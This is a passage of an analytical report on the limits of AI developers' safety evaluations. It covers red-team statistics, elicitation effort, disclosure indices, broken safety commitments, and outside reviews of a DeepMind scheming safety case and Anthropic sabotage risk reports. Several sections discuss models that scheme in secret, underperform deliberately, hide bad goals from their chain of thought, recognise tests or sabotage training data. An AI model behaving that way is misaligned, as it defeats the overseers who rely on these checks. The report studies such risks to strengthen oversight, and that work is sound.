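In an uplift trial, people attempt a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without a model's help. The developer decides who counts as a novice, how long participants get, which version of the model they use and whom to compare them with.

The choice of comparison group can change what a trial's result means. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic's virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview compared people using a helpful-only version with people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 and with people who had no model. The comparison with no model measures the total help a novice can get from AI, while the comparison with the older model measures only what the new one adds. A developer that used only the older model for comparison could report a small increase with every release while the total kept growing. Five releases that each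 added 5 percentage points to a novice's chance of success would together add 25 points.

Small trials can also miss large effects. Suppose 20% of novices succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it. A trial with 20 people in each group has less than a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so the developer can probably report "no significant uplift" for a model that doubles the success rate. With 100 people in each group, the chance rises to almost 90%. Readers can spot this weakness if the developer publishes the group sizes and the margin of error. They find it much harder to tell whether the participants tried hard or had enough training to use the model well.

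### What 3,000 failed attacks can prove

When red teaming finds no successful attacks, the most we can conclude is an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose testers make 3,000 attacks and none succeeds. If each attack independently had the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%.

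```
(1 - p)^3000 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/3000)
p = 0.000998, or almost exactly 3/3000
```

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, a shortcut called the **rule of three** that works for any number of trials above about 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they had not yet seen a particular complication.

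An attack success rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be low enough, because an attacker who automated 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

More seriously, the limit applies only to attacks like those the developer chose to try. If 1% of real attacks use a method that the developer never thought of and that always works, the real success rate is at least 1%, ten times the supposed limit. Testing another million attacks of the old kinds would not reveal this method.

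The 3,000 attacks may also be less varied than they look, because testers often write a few templates and generate many variants of each. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction for this. If the 3,000 attacks were 25 variants on each of 120 templates, and variants of the same template were only weakly correlated (0.1), they would be worth about 880 independent attacks, and the limit would rise to roughly 1 in 300. If variants of the same template always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 120 independent attacks and the limit would be 1 in 40. Likewise, a human expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial.

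A test that finds no harmful answers is strong evidence that a model doesn't produce them often. Kaur calculates that a model with a 1% rate of harmful answers would have only a 0.5% chance of producing none across 520 independent prompts. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 95%. Most of the catastrophic harms that frontier developers test for are presumably meant to be rare, so finding none in a test is much weaker evidence that the model won't cause them.

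Better testing can help more than additional testing. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which testers try their procedure on a model that they know has the dangerous ability. Suppose a red-teaming campaign finds the ability in 90% of models that have it and raises a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. If that campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model has the ability fall ninefold. An ordinary benchmark distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable control models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them. Without that figure, readers cannot judge how good a search was.

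### Elicitation effort as a hidden variable

A claim that a model cannot do something has all of these problems and some of its own. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind such a claim. The developer must have thought of the relevant ways to cause harm, chosen stand-in tasks that a dangerous model could not fail, and drawn out the model's full ability. If a model could cause the harm without the skill that a stand-in task requires, failure at the task proves little.

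If the developer publishes its threat model and tasks, readers can argue about them. It is harder to judge how much effort went into testing, and recent experiments show how much that can matter. McFadyen and colleagues gave models much larger token budgets than published tests typically use, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* did the same with cybersecurity tasks. AISI measured the models' time horizons, defined here as the length of task, based on how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with an 80% success rate.

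| Source | Test | Change in token budget | Change in result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cybersecurity tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million | From about 2 hours to 14 hours |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | +11.9 points |
| McFadyen and colleagues | FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | +11.7 points |
| McFadyen and colleagues | TerminalBench, tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | +1.3 points |
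| McFadyen and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | +0.3 points |
| McFadyen and colleagues | HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | +0.3 points |

The cybersecurity result is the most worrying. A developer that stopped testing at 2.5 million tokens would report that its model could handle tasks of about two hours, when the same model could handle fourteen-hour tasks with a bigger budget. An attacker can buy that bigger budget. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results in simulated attacks by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill.

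Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones. A developer that keeps the same token budget each year to make scores comparable may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

The software around a model, or scaffold, can matter as much as the budget. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on a set of tasks for general assistants. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 was 28 percentage points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, and 14 points when those runs counted as failures. One scaffold had different tools, which may explain part of the gap. For GPT-5.5, the gap was about 6 points. Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from a better scaffold on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would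 depend less on their scaffolds.

More effort often makes little difference, as the last rows of the table show. When METR (2026) quadrupled the token budget for Claude Opus 4.5 to 32 million, using Anthropic's own coding tool as the scaffold, the model's preliminary time horizon barely changed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token budget hardly helped one model on a cybersecurity benchmark, even though the model had run out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed.

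Publishing scores at several budgets is the most direct way to show whether effort mattered. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, that score is only a lower bound.

Testers can also have innocent reasons for setting low token budgets. AISI, which has no model to sell, capped its own time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Decisions about analysis also affect results, though the known example had a smaller effect. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

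### Dispositions, incident counts and the final judgement

Unlike capability tests, which measure what a model can do, assessments of its dispositions measure what it tends to do, such as whether it would deceive its developer or sabotage its work. Developers often test this with honeypots, staged situations where the model could misbehave and seemingly get away with it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that bad behaviour in a honeypot reveals a problem, but good behaviour cannot establish that there is none, particularly if the model recognises the test.

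When a developer tests how its own model behaves, it writes the scenarios and decides what counts as misbehaviour. For example, it decides whether a model that ignores an instruction in order to finish a task is disobedient or just too eager. Outsiders can test a released model with their own scenarios, but they cannot easily recreate the company's internal systems, where sabotage would do the most harm. Nobody has a true rate of misbehaviour to compare the results with, so the size of any distortion is unknown.

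Internal logs record what models did in real work, so they avoid the artificiality of staged tests. But the number of incidents a company reports also depends on how carefully it looked. Suppose two companies each have 200 serious incidents in a year. One catches 80% of them and reports 160, while the other catches 10% and reports 20. The company with better monitoring looks eight times worse. A narrow definition of "serious" would also lower a company's count. To compare the companies' safety, an outsider would need to see a sample of the raw logs, or plant some incidents and see whether the monitoring caught them.

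The overall judgement that risk is low depends on everything above it in the argument, plus a decision about how much risk to accept. Kaur sets out the arithmetic. Suppose the evidence leaves odds of 1 to 10 that a model is dangerous. A company that considers a harmful release five times as bad as a needless delay should release the model. A regulator that considers it a hundred times as bad should not, even if it agrees with the company about every test result. A company bears the losses from a delay itself, while much of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on other people, so there is reason to expect the company's ratio to be too low. Developers seldom publish such a ratio, and without one outsiders can criticise the reasoning but cannot say exactly where they disagree.

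### The case for trusting developers

Unlike the developer, an independent evaluator has no motive to search less thoroughly for a model's capabilities. But the evaluator may still underestimate them more than the developer does, because developers have better access and more time.

Developers also have reasons to be truthful. Charnock and colleagues note that when a company publishes details of its safety practices, others can check its later conduct against them, and that companies want regulators to believe they manage serious risks well. A company caught hiding a dangerous result could lose that trust and, under laws such as California's, face legal trouble. Some companies have published findings that cost them sales. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software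 flaws. The announcement also advertised how powerful the model was, but Anthropic gave up the sales it could have made from a general release.

These arguments are strongest where outsiders can check the result. Developers' GPQA scores closely match Epoch's, as one would expect whether companies were honest or feared being caught. The match is therefore little evidence of how they behave when nobody could catch them, for example if they searched half-heartedly for a dangerous ability.

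Familiarity with a model does not protect a developer from its own blind spots. According to Charnock and colleagues, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. Such gaps also weaken the legal incentive. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a company cannot report an incident that its monitoring missed.

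## How complete are the results that developers publish?

Even when a company's tests find a problem, the public learns only what the company chooses to publish. Several groups of researchers have used checklists to count what developers' reports include. This method can find missing information, such as a score with no margin of error, but not false information, because an invented score would also satisfy the checklist. Catching a false number requires a second source, such as a rerun of the test, the company's logs or a conflicting statement by the same company.

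A low mark in these studies therefore means that readers cannot judge the company's tests. The tests may still have been good.

### Three biology reports scored against STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues proposed the STREAM reporting standard after consulting 23 experts. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's results, the comparison with people or another baseline, and the interpretation. Some criteria apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones. A developer that leaves out a dangerous detail can still meet a criterion if an independent body has seen the detail and vouches for it in the report.

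*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met at all. No report included an example question, a detailed enough description of elicitation, or an account of what results would have led the company to a different conclusion.

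Individual reports did much worse than the three combined. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

A single omission can change how readers interpret a developer's results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers could tell only that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts on one test, because they took a harder version of it.

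Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped to write STREAM, so they were marking companies' reports against their own standard, which did not exist when the companies wrote those reports. They sent their marks to the companies for comment before finalising them. Their sample is small and old, and their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

### What the transparency and safety indices measure

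*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from training data to whistleblower policies. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

Companies published much more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 released capability results with their main model, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) did the same for risks. Only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of any score came from memorized answers.

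The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop is poor evidence that companies became more secretive, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the index's 100 indicators, made others stricter and scored a different group of companies. Companies did stop disclosing some information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the score sheet for o3, gave OpenAI a point for disclosing who had evaluated the model's risks, since it named several outside testers, including METR and the American and British government institutes. OpenAI missed another point because it did not disclose the terms of the pre-release testing or whether it involved any payment. It also got the point for publishing risk evaluations because it gave figures for each risk it had listed, and the scoring did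 not require anyone to judge whether those figures supported OpenAI's conclusion.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, does try to judge quality in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Two of the categories bear directly on published test results.

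| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies all got better grades for sharing information than for assessing risk, so in the reviewers' opinion disclosure is not their main weakness. The lowest grades are harder to interpret because the reviewers relied mostly on public material and on a survey the institute sent to the companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the four companies that did not answer the survey were Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which also had the four lowest overall scores. A company that tests carefully but discloses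 nothing could get much the same grade as one that does not test.

The reviewers' own views also matter. Axios notes that several are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral replied that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because those companies' customers can add the safety controls they need.

### Do outsiders report more than developers?

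Outside researchers publish far more detail than developers do on social impacts such as bias, privacy and energy use. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the reporting on seven subjects from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

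Part of this gap comes from how the researchers built their sample. They searched for outside studies subject by subject, so a study they found by searching for bias was bound to report something about bias, while a developer's report could score 0 on it. They also left out tests of dangerous capabilities such as biological weapons, where developers may report more.

The changes over time are more informative, because they compare developers with developers. The average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Developers evidently knew how to report these costs. In one of ten interviews by Reuel and colleagues, an employee of a for-profit developer said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". If that is right, readers would have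 been correct to treat missing figures as a sign of bad ones. Outsiders can't easily work out the missing figures, since they would need the company's data on computing power and data centres.

### Tests before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model before adding safeguards, to find out what it can do, or afterwards, to find out what it will do for an ordinary user. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies need to publish both sets of results. The earlier results show how much harm is possible if someone tricks the model, retrains it or steals its weights. The later results show how well the safeguards work against the attacks the testers tried.

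They illustrated the point with four models already on the market. Since they had no access to versions without safeguards, they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for models to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as requests a weapon-maker might type, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

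| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests several times as often as o1, but a reader who saw only the first column of results would think them equally risky. An attacker who got past o1's safeguards would gain more than one who got past Gemini 1.5 Pro's, because o1 knew a good deal more. The second column alone doesn't show that difference and would make the two models look about equally safe.

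With only 39 requests, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 50% is about 16 points either way, which is too small to explain the gap between GPT-4o and the other models. Whether GPT-4o's knowledge counts as dangerous depends on the cutoff. Bowen and colleagues called a model's knowledge dangerous if it answered more than 60% of the questions correctly, and they say in a summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), that this cutoff was arbitrary. With a cutoff of 80%, none of the four models would count as having dangerous knowledge, though GPT-4o's weak safeguards would still be a warning for later models.

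Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports and found that OpenAI had published results for o1 both with safeguards and in a version that rarely refused requests. Anthropic had published results only for versions of its models that rarely refused. Google had published results only for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, but it let customers retrain the model on data of their choice, which can remove those safeguards. Meta had written one sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks and had not said which version of Llama 3.1 it tested.

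One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety. If a model cannot help make a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the company will need safeguards for its next model and should find out early whether they work. Their proposal also guards against mistakes, because a developer that relies on its model being incapable has no other argument for safety if its testers missed something.

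When a developer publishes no test of its safeguards, outsiders can run one on the released model. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and found that two withstood the attacks while the other two were cheap to break.

### When the results do not support the conclusion

A report can contain every relevant score and still leave out the reason for its conclusion. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often publish high scores on dangerous tasks and then declare the model safe without explaining why the scores are not high enough to worry about.

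His example from OpenAI concerns o3 and biology. OpenAI rated a model High risk if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to do this, but concluded that o3 had not reached the threshold. It published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, meaning that it was becoming too easy to be useful for comparing strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts.

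Someone who saw only these scores might well have guessed that o3 was over the threshold. OpenAI may have had a good reason to think otherwise. For example, written tests do not measure skill with laboratory equipment, and a novice without that skill might fail. But OpenAI did not say whether this or something else was its reason, so nobody could challenge it. OpenAI also did not say what score would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI's framework provides for "indicative thresholds", set in advance, which the company could have published with the results.

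One of the scores also hid an important improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, using a format with one correct answer per question. When the test's makers later ran both models in a harder format, where a model must pick out every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI could not have followed the makers' recommended method, because they published it only after the o3 report.

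Stein-Perlman found similar gaps elsewhere. When Anthropic reported on an earlier model, it said that one set of biology tests was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that its models scored below the threshold on the same tests but did not repeat the warning. Google DeepMind first reported that a model scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research with one attempt, and later recalculated the score as about 0.72 with several attempts. Both scores can be accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would have badly underestimated what the model could do with more attempts.

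A commenter on the post defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests are short and need little memory, so a model that does well on them may be much less useful in a long real project. This is a reasonable argument for discounting high scores, and the companies could have made this kind of argument in their reports.

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 is better on this point. Anthropic accepts that its recent models can help with known weapons. For novel weapons, it published its benchmarks for the RNA task and its reason for thinking that success on the task was not enough. Readers can therefore disagree with that reason, but they still cannot work out which mix of task scores and expert ratings would have reversed the verdict.

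### Commitments that companies changed or missed

Outsiders can also compare what a company promised in its safety framework with what it did. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public record of such cases. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes four of them and the companies' replies.

- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model rated High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. The introduction to OpenAI's report said the company was activating the associated safeguards, while page 29 conceded that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the requirement only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. It also said that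 it had no robust way to test for that ability.
- **Google** updated its Deep Think system in the same month, and its score on a reasoning benchmark was 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests and found the system safe to launch.
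- **xAI** published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
- **Anthropic** dropped its central promise in February 2026, which was to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

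These cases differ in how much they reveal about developers' honesty. xAI published both the rule and the score that broke it, so anyone could see the conflict. OpenAI also disclosed its problem, though anyone who read only the introduction would have missed it. Of the four cases, only Google's suggests that the developer gave false information. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think update, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on this newer model. If so, Google's first reply was wrong, but the suspicion rests on timing, which does not prove it.

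Anthropic changed its rule openly, so a check against its current framework would find no violation. According to Axios, the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or removed similar promises to pause.

The explanation for Anthropic's change is unusually direct evidence about conflicts of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding a dangerous capability could have forced the company to slow down while its rivals carried on. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls under this pressure. To check this, outsiders would need to see the evidence Anthropic had when it made those calls, including what it never published.

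## What do outside reviewers find in a developer's own safety case?

METR has read internal Anthropic material for a series of reviews that began in 2025. A separate group reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case in April 2026, working almost entirely from public documents. Both checked whether the developer had looked harder for evidence that its system was safe than for reasons to doubt it. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to do this, and safety engineers knew about the problem long before AI companies wrote safety cases.

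### Why authors miss the faults in their own argument

In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. The Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire hazard. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, so the people working on the safety case treated it as paperwork to confirm that belief.

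Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sees this as confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits one's existing view. She proposes that the analyst instead try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave similarly wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to shift attention toward risk, but Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

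Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one already includes a search for **defeaters**, which are reasons why a claim could be false. For example, the small size of Anthropic's expert panel is a defeater for its claim that Mythos 5.1 lacks specialist skills. The author must answer each defeater with further evidence, or openly accept the remaining risk and explain why it is tolerable. This search is central to Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Its standard is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

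This corrects the bias only if somebody looks hard for defeaters and deals with them. An author who wants the case to succeed may do neither, which is a reason to have someone else do the search.

### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that Google DeepMind had published in May 2025. The argument concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. It depends on two abilities: stealth, or acting without overseers noticing, and situational awareness, or understanding its own circumstances. In outline, it runs as follows:

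```
PREMISE 1   To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs BOTH
            the stealth of the most skilled humans
            AND basic situational awareness.

PREMISE 2   Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

CONCLUSION  Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm,
            even if it were misaligned.
```

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the first with threat modelling, expert opinion and a comparison with human employees, and the second with tests of the model. If the first premise is false, the argument fails regardless of the test results, because a model might do severe harm without the abilities that DeepMind tested.

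Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers saw no internal documents. They followed Leveson's advice by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle too early on a shared view. They then checked the scope and logic of the argument, worked out for themselves how a model inside Google might cause severe harm, and assessed DeepMind's evidence. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", or structured arguments against the original. Many of the problems were visible on the first reading, especially to reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering.

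The reviewers could not tell what the safety case was for. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but Google's safety framework later described its own approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers came up with 14 purposes DeepMind might have had, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

DeepMind had not defined severe harm. In another paper, it had written that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers thought a company must at least say what scale of harm its own safety case covers. They defined severe harm themselves as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome.

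The most damaging criticism concerns the first premise. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary workplace oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to cause such harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy and no worked examples.

They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

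Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur would succeed. But the CrowdStrike update passed the company's ordinary controls and caused severe harm without anyone hiding anything, which is enough to put the premise in doubt.

For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words because numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness.

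The safety case also had no clear expiry date. DeepMind said it covered the model's immediate successors for about four months, but did not tie that limit to anything measurable. Because customers want models that plan better and understand their circumstances, the company would meanwhile be training models to improve at both, which could undermine the safety case.

DeepMind had itself listed some defeaters and said that the case would still hold for the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. Even a candid search for defeaters can fail this way, by listing doubts without resolving them.

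Barrett and colleagues say the gaps they found reflect the state of the field and are not a criticism of DeepMind alone. They praise the case as unusually explicit compared with most published justifications for releasing a model. They do not separate the gaps DeepMind could have closed from those it could not, but some needed no new science: DeepMind could have defined severe harm, described the deployment and said which decision the case supported. Ruling out deliberate underperformance by the model is much harder for any developer. So is showing that a model lacks an ability altogether, because tests only record how it behaved on particular tasks. The reviewers argue that such tests could never justify a decision this serious on their own. Like Feakins and colleagues, they also want evidence about how the company develops and manages its models.

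The review also has limits. Bloomfield helped create the method the team used to assess DeepMind's case, and some team members had never worked on a safety case before. The team applied the standard for a deployment decision to what may have been only a research paper. They found that the argument for safety was weak, but did not find that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

### METR's first review of an Anthropic report

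METR's reviews of Anthropic had a large advantage over this one, because METR could ask questions and see unpublished evidence. Its first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of sabotage from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

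According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind an earlier ruling that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm or deny ten assumptions, including that Anthropic knew of nothing else essential for judging the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. Such a checklist makes it harder to mislead by omission, because a company that is hiding something has to give a false answer instead of staying silent. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

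METR's questions led to one important correction, though Anthropic had to find the evidence for it. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of that text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

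METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, and agreed with Anthropic on each of the nine routes to sabotage that the report considered. An earlier draft of its review had listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After revisions on both sides, 3 significant and 9 minor issues remained, and METR thought none of them serious enough to overturn the conclusion. The three significant issues were:

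- The model might pursue a bad goal without ever putting it into words in its chain of thought, so a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed.
- It might recognise that it was being tested, which would undermine the alignment tests on which the argument leaned heavily.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of a later model.

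These points did not worry METR much, partly because Opus 4 was too limited to pose much danger. That reason will not apply to more capable models, so the same gaps would matter more in a later report.

The redactions were small, and the public version marks each one. They covered matters such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR judged that they reasonably balanced Anthropic's commercial interests against the public's interest in transparency. Only two were material to METR's assessment: estimates of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, which METR could not verify, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic also had the right to check METR's review for confidential information before publication, and changed nothing.

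### Two reviews in early 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR read an unredacted version of the report and reviewed two drafts, from February 11 and March 3. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. As before, it disagreed mainly about Anthropic's alignment assessment, which it doubted was sensitive enough to catch a misaligned model, particularly one that could tell when it was being tested.

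METR was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement in March is therefore evidence that the risk was low, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's argument was good enough on release day.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's reporting, the argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. METR accepted the conclusion but called the report's evidence inadequate and criticised the staff survey on which the report partly relied. METR had more evidence than the report's readers. According to METR, Anthropic had shared an internal review, some results from tracking signs of faster research, the survey questions and details of its follow-up with participants. METR had also seen five passages that the public version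 left out, and evidence from outside the company had appeared since the report.

Unlike in the pilot, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep this evidence from the public. Readers therefore learned that the conclusion was probably correct but that the published argument did not establish it.

### November 2026: most of the key evidence redacted

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, rather than only criticising an argument that Anthropic had written. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the eleven-week project, which ended on October 29, and took no payment from Anthropic. METR held about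 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. It did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The published figures leave a lot of room for doubt:

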